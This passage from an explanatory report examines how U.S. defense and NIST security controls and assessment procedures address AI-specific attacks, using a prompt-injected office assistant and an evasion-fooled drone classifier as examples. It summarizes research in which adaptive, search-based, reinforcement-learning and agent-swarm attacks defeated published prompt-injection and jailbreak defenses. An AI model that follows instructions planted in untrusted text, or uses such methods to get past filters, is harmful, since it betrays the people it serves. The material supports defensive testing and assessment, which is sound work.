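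AC-6 gives System B almost no protection. The classifier has no tools or permissions worth taking away, and a false report of an empty road does harm by misleading the analyst who reads it.

### Controls that require an activity

CA-8 requires penetration tests. NIST's catalog leaves blanks for how often the owner must run them and on which systems, but it does not require the system to withstand them. Suppose a team spends two weeks attacking the network ports, passwords and radio link of System B's ground station and reports two weak passwords. Because they are network specialists, nobody thinks to test the classifier with a painted truck, but the owner has still satisfied CA-8. The owner would also have satisfied it if the team had brought a painted truck and the classifier had missed it every time, although the authorizing official could then read about the failure in the file.

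SA-11(2) requires the developer to model threats and analyze vulnerabilities while building and testing the system. A developer can study evasion attacks thoroughly, conclude that the classifier is vulnerable, and hand over the analysis without changing the classifier. But SA-11(2) also has a blank for the acceptance criteria that the developer's evidence must meet. An owner could require a result by filling in a maximum attack success rate, such as the share of painted trucks that the classifier may miss, with a stated attacker and number of trials. People who want officials to insist on measured robustness therefore don't need a new control, but they do need owners to fill in a number, because the blank also accepts "a completed report."

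The department lists CA-8 and SA-11(2) for developing a model but not for using one. System A's owner buys a finished model, so they would mostly consult the list for systems in use and might never consider either control unless the CNSSI 1253 baseline includes them. That list also recommends a general risk assessment (RA-3) only for the infrastructure.

The department writes that testing in a realistic contested environment is needed to be sure of mitigations for supply chain threats, such as poisoned training data and compromised hardware. It does not say the same for evasion or injection, where the case for testing is at least as strong. Checking a supplier's records can help against poisoned data, but it does not show whether paint will fool the finished classifier.

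Vulnerability scanning, RA-5, also applies to models in use. The owner must scan at set intervals and fix what the scans find within a set time. The department describes the scans partly as a search for CVEs, numbered entries in a public catalog of known software flaws. The libraries that load and run a model can have such flaws, so System B is worth scanning. A tendency to miss painted trucks has no CVE number, so it will not appear in the results. The department also points teams to AI-specific scanning tools in one of its online portals but says they do not yet replace the ordinary scanners.

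### Controls that require a result

SI-2, flaw remediation, requires an organization to identify, report and correct system flaws and to install security updates within a set time. Whether System B satisfies it depends on what counts as a flaw. If the weakness to painted roofs is a flaw, nobody knows how to correct it completely, and the owner must record the control as unmet. If only problems with a vendor's patch count as flaws, the owner satisfies SI-2 once it installs the latest update. Most owners will probably take the second view, because much of the control concerns updates and an assessor can easily check them. The advantage of the stricter first view is that it puts the weakness on record.

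SI-10 requires the system to check that its inputs are valid, for instance in their length, characters and range of values. This works well for the clinic's appointment form, where the programmer can specify what a surname looks like and reject anything else. System B can check that a frame has the right dimensions, that every pixel value is between 0 and 255, and that the frame came from the right drone. A frame with a painted truck in it passes all these checks because it is a valid photograph. System A can check an email's size and attachment types, but these checks don't catch a sentence telling the assistant what to do, which is ordinary English like most of the office's legitimate mail.

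The department also lists an enhancement, SI-10(3), under which the owner verifies that the system behaves predictably when it receives invalid input. It applies only after the system has recognized the input as invalid.

SI-15 requires the system to check that a program's output is consistent with the expected content. System B's classifier is supposed to report either a vehicle or no vehicle, so its output would still pass this check when an attacker hides a truck. The control is more useful for System A, where a filter could stop any message that contains a contract number or a restricted marking. The filter would not stop a price comparison that leaves out some of the bids, because it looks like any other price comparison.

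SI-10 and SI-15 would block the attacks if the owner could define valid input or expected output narrowly enough. For System A, such a definition would exclude free text from strangers. For System B, it would have to separate true pictures of the road from misleading ones, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve.

### NIST's unfinished overlay

An overlay can fill in a control's blanks and rewrite its explanation for one kind of system. NIST's overlay project (COSAiS, renamed COSIS in October 2026) could therefore settle much of what the Department of Defense left open. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the catalog's controls provide a foundation for managing risk to AI systems with methods similar to those for any other software. That claim is reasonable for accounts, servers and logs, but more doubtful for the model's own weaknesses.

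The project is late. NIST first hoped to publish a draft of one overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, in an annotated outline for a workshop, NIST (2026) moved the target for the first draft to April through June. By early December, it had still not posted that draft on the project's page. NIST plans to start with the overlay for predictive AI, followed by those for generative AI, AI developers and AI agents, and to finalize them all in 2027 if it has the resources. System A's owner will probably need the overlays for generative AI and AI agents because the system uses tools.

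In the outline, NIST wrote tailored text for 11 controls and listed 48 more as candidates. The outline uses two example workflows, one that predicts machine failures from sensor data and one that screens job applicants' resumes. A job applicant, like the driver of the painted truck, supplies the input and gains if the model gets it wrong, though neither workflow otherwise resembles a drone filming a road. NIST also assumes that the system is rated moderate and already meets the general federal baseline for that rating. The Department of Defense selects controls from CNSSI 1253, and an official could easily rate System B's integrity as high, so the department's system owners would have to adapt the overlay before using it.

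The outline uses the word "evasion" once, under SI-4(2), which concerns automated tools for real-time monitoring. NIST wants automated methods to identify attempts to subvert the model, including poisoning and evasion, but it doesn't explain how they would recognize an evasion attack. NIST's own taxonomy of attacks, on which it is building the overlays, offers little hope of reliable detection. Under SC-5(3), a control against denial of service, the outline also describes altered inputs that hurt a model's performance, which is a form of evasion. The remedy there is again to monitor for activity outside known limits.

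NIST tags each control with codes for the attacks it addresses. Four of the 11 controls have the code NISTAML.022, which appears to stand for evasion. They are impact analysis before a change (CM-4), SA-11(2), reuse of threat information from earlier projects (SA-15(8)), and quality metrics (SA-15(1)). The first three require an activity. Under CM-4, for example, an owner studies how a change in software or data might affect the model's behavior. This would be useful each time System A's vendor replaced its model, but the owner can finish the study and still have a vulnerable model.

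SA-15(1) comes closest to requiring measured robustness. It requires a developer to define quality metrics at the start and provide evidence of meeting them. NIST suggests that the metrics can serve as benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack, and it does not expect an organization to deploy a model that falls short of them. This would give an authorizing official a reason to reject System B based on a test score, which nothing in the Department of Defense's tables does. But the organization chooses the metrics and the passing score, and it could set a score the classifier already meets. Performance against known attacks may also be a poor guide to how the classifier would handle a pattern that a driver invents after the test.

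SI-10, SI-15 and CA-8 are only on the list of candidates, so NIST has not yet said what valid input or expected output would mean for a model. Its closest guidance, under SI-3(8), suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as software identifies SQL injection attacks. That makes sense for a model that reads sensor values. If NIST repeats this suggestion in the overlay for generative AI, it will encourage the comparison with SQL injection that David C warned against.

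The table shows where the main candidates appear in the two documents. The middle columns give the department's recommendations for AI models, and "tailored" means NIST has written draft text for the control.

| Control | What it requires | Department's list, model in development | Department's list, model in use | NIST outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Limits on surroundings | Yes | Yes | Tailored |
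| CA-8, penetration testing | Activity | Yes | No | Candidate |
| SA-11(2), threat modeling | Activity, or a result if the owner sets one | Yes | No | Tailored |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Activity, plus fixes for what it finds | No | Yes | Tailored |
| SA-15(1), quality metrics | A result that the organization sets | No | No | Tailored |
| SI-2, flaw remediation | Result | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
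| SI-10, input validation | Result | No | Yes | Candidate |
| SI-15, output filtering | Result | Yes | Yes | Candidate |

### The mapping for System A

The owner of System A can choose among the department's recommendations, and the same freedom weakens a newer rule that depends on them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reported that, since September 8, 2026, the department's components may use an AI service to develop proprietary software only if the service has official authorization and its developers have followed the guide's cybersecurity requirements. Because of that freedom, two services could both meet the rule with quite different safeguards. The rule covers System A, an office assistant, only if someone uses it to write code.

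Against prompt injection, the owner would start with AC-6, AC-4 and SC-7, which limit what the assistant can reach and where it can send things. SI-15 could add a filter on outgoing messages. The owner should also consider SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources or approved formats. It is in the catalog and among NIST's candidates but not on the department's list. If the assistant read mail only from suppliers with current contracts, most outsiders could no longer send it instructions, but the supplier with the weak bid still could, and so could someone who had broken into a supplier's mailbox.

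SI-20 (Tainting), which the department does list, means planting identifiable data in a system so that the owner can tell if someone has taken data out. The supply office could put a fake contract in the shared folder and watch for it to turn up elsewhere. That would reveal a leak after the fact, but it would do nothing about a doctored price comparison, because the control does not cover marking untrusted text for the model. To find out how often the assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email, the owner would have to add CA-8 from the development list and include prompt injection in the test's scope.

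Jailbreaks are not listed among the threats, so the owner would have to add them. The long list of identification controls is useful here because the attacker is a member of staff with an account. IA-2 ties each request to a named person, and AC-2(12) covers monitoring accounts for unusual behavior. These controls deter staff who could lose their jobs, but they do little against someone using a stolen account. They also depend on records of what people typed. The department recommends the audit family (AU) for development but not for systems in use, so the owner would have to rely on the general baseline for logging.

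### The mapping for System B

For the owner of System B, few controls apply to a painted roof, and most of those need additions before they are useful. CM-6, which governs configuration settings, is a good place to record the minimum altitude that a masking defense would need. The owner can take SA-11(2) from the development list and use it to set the share of painted trucks that the classifier may miss. SA-15(1) can be used to make that number a condition of deployment, but it is on neither of the department's lists, so the owner would have to take it from the catalog.

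The owner can also add a safeguard that does not depend on the classifier. Analysts look only at the frames that the classifier flags, so a truck that it misses gets no human attention. Suppose that, for each second of video, the software has a 1 in 50 chance of sending a frame to an analyst, whatever the classifier reported. The analyst would see about 72 extra frames an hour. If a painted truck stays in view for 100 seconds, the chance that the analyst receives at least one frame showing it is 1 - 0.98^100, or about 87%. The pattern on the roof does not change that figure, although the truck still has to be visible to a person and the analyst still has to notice it. For a truck that crosses the picture in ten seconds, the chance is only about 18%, so the drone's speed and altitude also matter.

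No control on the department's list describes this safeguard. The owner could file it under CA-7, continuous monitoring, but would have to explain it in the security plan. An owner who only worked down the list would probably never think of it, and the authorizing official would see a complete set of controls with or without it.

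## Judging whether a control is in place and whether it works

After the owner of System A writes the security plan, an assessor has to judge each control in it. NIST's Special Publication 800-53A, a companion to the control catalog, provides a procedure for assessing each control. The fifth revision came out in January 2022, and NIST (2025) updated it in August 2025 to match changes in the catalog.

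### How the procedure works

NIST splits each control into determination statements, which are short claims that an assessor can confirm or reject. In the fourth revision, NIST used CP-9, the control for backups, as its example. For users' data, CP-9 yields two statements, that the organization has defined how often to make backups and that it makes them that often. An office that chose weekly backups but makes them monthly would meet the first statement but fail the second. The frequency has to fit the recovery goals in the office's contingency plan, which the office also writes.

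An assessor can gather evidence in three ways. Examining means reading or inspecting things such as backup logs. Interviewing means talking to the people responsible. Testing means running something under set conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do, such as by making a backup and checking the result. An assessor need not use all three. For CP-9(3), a stricter control that requires separate storage for critical backups, NIST's example suggests documents and interviews but no test.

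Two settings determine how much work goes into each method. Depth is how rigorous and detailed the work is, and coverage is how many things the assessor looks at and of what types. Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. The organization bases these values on how much assurance it wants, and the assessor proposes them in an assessment plan that needs approval.

The assessor then records one of two findings for each statement. According to *800-53a*, an unofficial set of notes on the fifth revision, "satisfied" means that the control has met the objective with a "fully acceptable result". "Other than satisfied" means that the assessor found possible anomalies in how the control operates or is implemented, which the organization may need to address. The owner can correct a weakness before the report is final, and the assessor then checks the control again.

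### A prompt-injection filter on System A

Suppose the owner of System A buys a filter that reads each incoming email before the assistant does and holds back any message that seems to contain instructions for an AI. The owner lists the filter under SI-10, the control for input validation, which has a blank for the inputs that the system must check, and fills in "email from outside the department". The assessor must now decide whether the owner has defined the inputs, which is easy to see from the plan, and whether the system checks their validity.

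For the validity check, the assessor examines the vendor's manual, the filter's settings and a month of logs, in which the filter held back 212 messages. The assessor interviews the administrator, who explains how staff release messages that the filter stopped by mistake. The assessor then runs a static test with 100 ordinary emails and 100 that contain injected instructions from a public collection. The filter passes 99 of the ordinary emails and stops 97 of the others. The vendor had promised that the filter would stop 95, so the assessor records "satisfied".

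The finding is honest, and the evidence is useful because it shows that the filter is on, that it stops most attacks of the kinds already in circulation, and that the staff know how to run it. An attacker who copies a message from the internet will probably fail.

Because the filter is a commercial product, the supplier with the weak bid can get a copy, reword the email until the copy lets it through, and then send it to the supply office once. An afternoon of rewording would probably be enough to defeat a filter that only matches phrases from public collections, but no amount might defeat one that somehow recognized an instruction in any wording. Both filters could stop 97 of the 100 test emails, and the manual, settings and administrator's answers could be the same for both, so the assessor cannot tell which one the office has bought. Stronger attacks have already defeated most of the defenses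 that researchers proposed for image classifiers, which is a good reason to suspect that the filter is closer to the phrase matcher.

The logs do not help either, because a malicious email that gets through looks like any other email the filter passed. The determination statement is also still true, since the system does check the validity of the supplier's email but wrongly accepts it as valid.

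The assessor may see even less evidence than this. If System A inherits the filter from its cloud provider, the provider's assessor evaluates the filter, and System A's assessor only confirms that System A uses it. This makes sense for the guards at the data center's doors, who protect every customer equally. But the provider's assessor may have tested the filter on questions users typed into a chat window and not on mail from strangers.

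An assessor can also rely on the vendor's own test results. NIST's conditions for this include checking that the vendor tested the product in a configuration and environment like the one in the plan. For a filter in front of a language model, the environment should include the model, because an email that gets past the filter may have no effect on one model but let an attacker control another. The test results may therefore not hold once the vendor of System A replaces the model.

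### The same filter at greater depth

SP 800-53A does not require an assessor to stop there. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), which announced the draft fifth revision, said that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork". Assessors are supposed to find out whether controls produce the desired outcome. NIST's announcement of the final version (2022) also listed achieving security outcomes among the things the procedures verify. The desired outcome of the filter is presumably that strangers cannot give the assistant orders, and the assessor in the example collected little evidence about that.

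In a comprehensive test, the testers know the internals of what they are testing in detail, including its design and source code, and how it fits into its surroundings. Testers of the filter would know which parts of an email it reads and how it scores them, so they could make the test adaptive by writing messages aimed at the gaps. Comprehensive coverage would also extend the test beyond email, because System A reads documents from outside the department too, and an instruction in a shared document never passes through the email filter.

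The procedure also gives guidance on what a penetration test plan should define. The right-hand column shows how the owner and assessor might fill in the plan for System A.

| The plan defines | Possible entry for System A |
|---|---|
| Environment | A copy of the assistant with its real permissions and invented contract files |
| Attack surface | Email, attachments and shared documents |
| Threat source | A supplier who can send mail and buy the filter but has no account |
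| Attacker's objective | A price comparison that leaves out a rival's bid |
| Level of effort | Two testers for ten working days |
| Rules of engagement | No messages to real staff or suppliers |

If testers first succeed on the fourth day, NIST treats the effort they needed as an indicator of how well the system resists attack. CA-8, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8 Mappings*, likewise describes penetration testing as a way to determine how well a system resists adversaries with limited time, resources and skills. The system's owner can add CA-8(1), which requires independent testers, who have no conflict of interest over the system, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*.

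This comes close to measured robustness, because the plan states who the attacker is and how much effort they can spend, but it does not require a number of attempts. NIST asks for a "sufficiently large sample" in comprehensive testing, meaning a sample of the things under assessment, such as servers or filters. A break-in that works once on ordinary software will usually work again, but a language model often picks its next token partly at random, so the same email might succeed once in five tries. The owner of System A would need to add the number of trials to the plan.

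The correct finding after the break-in is also unclear. An assessor who reads the determination statement literally could mark SI-10 as satisfied, because the filter did check the email, and describe the break-in elsewhere in the report. Another assessor could choose "other than satisfied", because passing malicious mail seems like an anomaly in the filter's operation. The guidance does not specify which finding is right. According to the guidance, penetration testing can even be viewed as a way to learn about a system's weaknesses rather than to verify its security features.

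NIST's definitions are less demanding than its stated purpose. Assessors use the results of all three methods to judge a control's "existence, functionality, correctness, completeness", and its potential for improvement. Even comprehensive testing is meant to show that controls are in place and "free of obvious errors", and to give more grounds for confidence that they work correctly and consistently. People can therefore cite NIST both to argue that documented risk is enough, using these definitions, and to argue for measured robustness, using the sentence about outcomes.

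The owner can avoid this dispute by writing a requirement into the security plan, for example that the supplier in the table must not succeed in more than 2% of 500 attempts. Assessors may write extra procedures for requirements the catalog does not cover, so they could turn this one into a determination statement and judge it like any other.

The main obstacle is the cost of testers' time. The test in the table takes 20 working days. If System A had 300 controls, testing each one this way would take 6,000 working days, or about 26 years of work for one person. NIST expects organizations to balance spending on assessments against spending on the controls themselves, so most controls will get a quick look. That is reasonable for the log storage, but harder to justify for the few controls between a stranger's text and the model, where a quick look reveals the least.

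### What testers found in weapon systems

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has some evidence on what happens when officials rely on lists of controls. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) drew on reports of the military's cybersecurity tests of selected weapon systems from 2012 to 2017, mostly systems still in development. GAO also interviewed staff from nine major weapons programs, along with testers and outside experts. The vulnerabilities were classified, so the public version does not name the systems.

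In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several programs had installed commercial or open source software without changing the default password, which the testers looked up on the internet. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. In another case the intrusion detection system detected the intrusion, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

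Many program officials, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity test, told GAO that their systems were secure. They based this on the controls they had applied. Officials from one agency had no test results and offered a list of controls instead. Other officials told GAO that controls were necessary but not sufficient, and that penetration tests were a better guide to security than compliance documents.

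GAO's best example of the difference is a system that limited each user to the functions of their role. An assessor could have read the policy, checked the accounts and recorded that the control was in place. The control worked as designed, but the system sent its internal traffic unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them.

Documented weaknesses were not always fixed either. One test team found that a program had fixed only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and used the others to take control. The program's staff said they had a solution but had not put it in place, and blamed a contractor. This counts somewhat against the view that documenting residual risk is enough, although nothing suggests that an official had knowingly accepted the 19 remaining weaknesses.

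GAO did not compare systems that met many controls with systems that met few, so its evidence does not measure how closely compliance tracks security. Its auditors chose the test reports and program offices to cover different services and types of weapon, so the results cannot be generalized to all systems. Some of the flaws may also have been gone by the time the systems entered service. But the tests probably missed many other flaws. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, one team had only 41 hours, and the testers tended to imitate attackers of low or moderate skill.

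The test results are also old. GAO noted that they generally reflected practices from before the department's policy changes, which began in 2014. The department had not applied its cybersecurity policies to weapon systems until a few years before the report. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well assessors apply the current instruction or the current SP 800-53A.

Most of the flaws that GAO described had known fixes, such as changing a password, encrypting traffic or having someone read the logs. A careful assessor could have found many of them using the ordinary procedure, and the owner could have fixed them. So GAO's findings are good evidence that people apply controls badly, but weaker evidence about controls that fail even when applied well, such as the filter on System A.

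GAO's explanation of firewalls is more relevant to the filter. A firewall blocks or allows traffic according to rules, but nobody can write a rule for every situation, and attackers look for a way in that the rules do not cover. A filter for injected instructions has the same weakness. But the owner of a firewall can block everything except a short list of approved connections, while an office whose job is to read suppliers' mail cannot easily restrict that mail to a short list of approved sentences.

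Some program officials told GAO that the tests were unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Testers and National Security Agency officials replied that real adversaries don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra access lets testers imitate more capable attackers in the time they have. The owner of System A could make the same complaint about testers who have the filter's source code. The reply is fairly convincing in that case too, since the supplier has months to experiment and the testers have two weeks.

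A test official at the department also raised a problem with the nine-second password, saying that the time it takes to break in is not a useful measure of security. A determined adversary can spend months or years on one system, so the difference between a few hours and a few days doesn't matter. This also counts against NIST's use of the testers' effort as an indicator. Four days of work may deter a supplier who wants one contract, but it would not deter a foreign intelligence service. The testers' effort is useful only when considered together with the threat source in the test plan.

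### The "static checklists" criticism

In September 2025 the department's own leaders made a similar complaint. When the Department of War introduced its new five-phase scheme, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, it said the Risk Management Framework had relied too heavily on "static checklists" and manual processes. It said the framework neglected operational needs and the ability of systems to survive a cyberattack, left systems vulnerable to sophisticated adversaries, and slowed deliveries to the field. The announcement gave no test results to support these claims. MeriTalk reported that Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, had been promising for months to "blow up" the old framework.

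The Construct's phases are design, build, test, onboard and operations. They follow a system's development more closely than the framework's six steps do. The test phase includes stress testing before a system reaches full operating capability. The department also listed ten principles, including automation, a focus on the most important controls, reuse of assessments across systems, and "threat-informed testing", which usually means basing tests on what real adversaries do.

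Threat-informed testing could help with System A if the testers include prompt injection among the threats and are free to adapt their attacks. If they only replay adversaries' past attacks, they are running another static test, even with a better set of emails.

Automation may have the opposite effect. The fourth revision of NIST SP 800-53A describes the kinds of evidence that software can collect about a system's safeguards, such as configuration settings, installed software, and whether a countermeasure is running. Software could therefore confirm every minute that System A's filter is on and up to date. Checking that often would be better than an annual check for the log storage, where the setting is what matters. But the software would also report the filter as running while it let the supplier's email through. Reusing assessments has a similar weakness, because the second system may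 have a different model behind the same filter.

The Construct's legal status is still unclear in late 2026. The announcement referred to its implementation and to the Risk Management Framework as "previous", and MeriTalk reported that the Construct replaces the framework. But the 2022 instruction still appears to be in force, so System A's assessor is probably working under it, though leaders may want the new approach.

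Defenders of the older framework reply that it was never meant to be a checklist. GAO's list of policy changes supports them. It shows that the department adopted the framework in 2014, not 2022 as MeriTalk wrote, and that the 2014 instruction already called for a risk-based approach. NIST rejected checklists in 2021, four years before the Construct. Kroger, the contractor, blames the framework's slowness on the people who misuse it and would presumably blame them for shallow assessments too.

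The reply describes the text correctly, but the framework is still partly at fault. SP 800-53A allows both deep and shallow assessments and leaves the choice to organizations that are usually short of time and testers, so shallow assessments are likely despite what the introduction says about checklists. In 2014 the department replaced an earlier process that also applied a long series of controls, and in 2025 it made much the same criticism of the replacement. The Construct's announcement does not set a minimum depth for testing either, so the Construct may also lead to shallow assessments.

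At a conference in San Diego in February 2026, Daniel Corbin, a technical director in the Marine Corps office responsible for its networks, said that for now his team treats AI like traditional IT systems during security certification, while it works out the most secure way to adopt AI (MeriTalk, 2026). He said the team was concentrating on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. MeriTalk also reported continuing concerns about weaknesses specific to AI, including data injection and manipulation of the model after deployment.

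This is a reporter's paraphrase of one official, and it does not show that Marine assessors skip attacks on the model. Treating an AI system like other IT also makes some sense, since accounts, servers and network connections need the same care with or without a model on them. Corbin expressed concern that a system put on the network too quickly could endanger everything else there, and ordinary controls are good at limiting that risk. But they would not show how often System A follows a stranger's instructions or how many painted trucks System B misses.

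At the same conference, Robert Keisler, who directs data science and AI at a Navy engineering center, urged the department to set measures of effectiveness and performance before it approves uses of AI, and to strengthen its evaluations. He did not mention attacks in particular, but if the owner of System A followed his advice, then before the assessor arrived the owner would have to decide how often the filter may fail and against whom.

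## Testing a defense against attackers who adapt to it

The supplier with the weak bid can practice on a copy of System A's filter, so testers have to adapt their attacks too if they want to estimate the supplier's chances. But adaptive attackers vary widely. Two teams ran adaptive tests on PIGuard, a published detector of injected instructions. One team's attacks succeeded about 6% of the time and the other's 71%. Testers therefore have to specify in the test plan which attacker they are imitating before they start.

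### What the plan has to fix

A plan for attacking a model has to fix the attacker's goal, access, budget and skill, and define success.

The attacker's goal matters because models resist some goals better than others. A model might refuse a stranger's instruction to delete files because deleting files looks dangerous, and so pass a test without being any better at ignoring strangers' instructions. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) deliberately gave their attackers harmless goals. In one test case, a user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it log health readings as well. The supplier's goal also looks harmless, since leaving one bid out of a price comparison doesn't seem criminal.

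*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with full access has the model's weights and can calculate how any change to the input would affect the output. An attacker with access to scores can send inputs and see how confident the model was in each answer. The weakest attacker sees only the answers. If System A runs on an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, every supplier has full access to the model itself.

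What the attacker knows about the defense is a separate question. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker knows everything except secret credentials. That assumption is sensible for a commercial filter that comes with a manual.

The budget is the number of tries, the hours and the computing power. Skill used to depend on the testers' experience, but it now also depends on which AI model writes the attacks.

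The test plan should define attack success, because teams count it differently. Kurakin and colleagues count an attack as successful in a test case if any one of the attacker's tries works, while other teams count the share of individual attacks that work. The plan should also measure how well the assistant does ordinary work, since a filter that blocks every email stops all attacks but also blocks legitimate email. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also record how often the assistant finishes the user's task, both with and without an attack.

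| The plan fixes | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The price comparison leaves out a rival's bid | The classifier misses a truck |
| Access | The attacker owns a copy of the filter and can email the office | The attacker cannot query the classifier but can train a similar one |
| Budget | 300 wordings, the best of them sent 500 times | Ten paint patterns, 50 drone passes each |
| Skill | Two testers with a leading AI model to help them | Two testers who have fooled classifiers with printed patterns before |
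| Success | The bid is missing and the comparison otherwise looks normal | The classifier flags no frame during the whole pass |

### The record with image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers learned years ago that a defense can pass its makers' tests and still be weak. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Their makers claimed the defenses worked even against attackers with full access.

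Such attackers normally use the gradient, a calculation that shows which way to nudge each pixel. Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient useless. A defense might, for example, round every pixel value to one of a few levels, so that a tiny nudge usually changes nothing and the calculation returns zero. The standard attack then fails, although the pictures that fool the classifier still exist. Athalye and colleagues found them by replacing steps like the rounding with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly.

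By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defense knew that they had to attack it themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 of the defenses they selected from leading conferences, even though the researchers who proposed them had already tried to attack them. They chose the defenses for their teaching value, so the result does not mean that every defense of the time was weak, but an assessor should be careful when a vendor writes that its own staff attacked the product and could not break it.

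### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, argued that language model researchers had forgotten this lesson. Most teams tested their defenses on fixed collections of old attacks, or with generic attack programs and little computing power. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using the method they thought most likely to work against each one.

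All their methods repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. The methods differ in how they produce new texts:

- Gradient attacks calculate which words to swap. They are unreliable on text, because there is no half step between one word and another.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when one works.
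- Search attacks keep a pool of promising texts and have a language model write variations on them.
- Human attackers rely on ingenuity. More than 500 people took part in an online contest.

The table shows the results of the automated attacks.

| Defense | How it works | Attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
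| RPO | Adds an optimized instruction to the prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Puts a separate filter around the model | Search | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Puts a separate filter around the model | Search | Above 90% |
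| Model Armor | Puts a separate filter around the model | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Puts a separate filter around the model | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a dummy request and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

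The makers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The first two rows show how much the choice of test matters. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. If System A's assessor had used only the fixed attacks, any of these three defenses would have looked better than the filter that stopped 97 of 100.

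People did even better than the programs. The contestants together succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. The contestants found 265 working attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, often with little information about the system. An assessor who runs only an automated tool will therefore probably miss attacks that a patient person would find.

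Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defense can be broken, so they assume an attacker with a lot of computing power. They acknowledge that this leaves open how hard a defense is to break, but argue that it should not count as secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in 24 hours.

The rates also come from different test sets with different definitions of success, so the table does not show that PIGuard is better than PromptGuard. Data Sentinel's figure, for instance, is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's. A failed attack proves little, because in the researchers' view it does not establish that the defense works. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may be most of those who attack the supply office.

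### New tests in 2026

He and colleagues retested seven of the same 12 defenses on a small model, Qwen3-4B. They took the highest attack success rate against each defense and averaged these rates across the defenses. The average was 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On another small model the gap was 11.5 points.

Some of the gap between the static and adaptive results may come from the choice of cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on 40 that He and colleagues chose for being vulnerable, to save computing time. The adaptive average is also far below the rates in the table for the same defenses, but the models, attacks and budgets were different. An official who saw only one of these studies would get a very different idea of how well the defenses work depending on which one it was.

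The other retest concerns JBShield, a jailbreak defense. It checks the numbers inside a language model, as the model processes a prompt, for one signal typical of harmful requests and another typical of jailbreaks. It flags the prompt only if both signals pass a threshold. Derya and Sunar (2026) saw in *Revisiting JBShield* that an attacker therefore needs to suppress only one of them. They searched for prompts that kept the harm signal low and still got the model to comply.

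JBShield's makers had reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, including against an attack that they had modified to target these signals. Derya and Sunar's attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average against the detector on Llama-3-8B, and 53.4% at best. Against the full system, which also tries to neutralize what it detects, it succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Their first, simpler attempts did not work consistently, so testers who had stopped there could have honestly reported that JBShield resisted the attack. The attack needs the model's weights, so it is a greater threat to an office that runs an open-weight model than to one that rents a closed model.

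Kurakin and colleagues tested much newer models in November 2026. Their attacker was a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and a ranking of the best attempts. Each agent got 20 tries on each of 100 test cases, for a total of 320 tries per case. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most robust model in the test, resisted in 66 of the 100 cases when another copy of Argon ran the swarm. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in one case each.

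The attacker's budget and skill both changed the result. With only 150 tries, Argon resisted in 87% of cases. When a weaker model ran the swarm with the same number of tries, Argon resisted in 97% to 100%. A vendor who tested Argon in October with one of these weaker attackers could have reported almost perfect resistance, but the report would have been out of date as soon as attackers could use Argon. An authorizing official who relies on a test result should therefore ask which model ran the attack, and ask for a new test when a much better model comes out.

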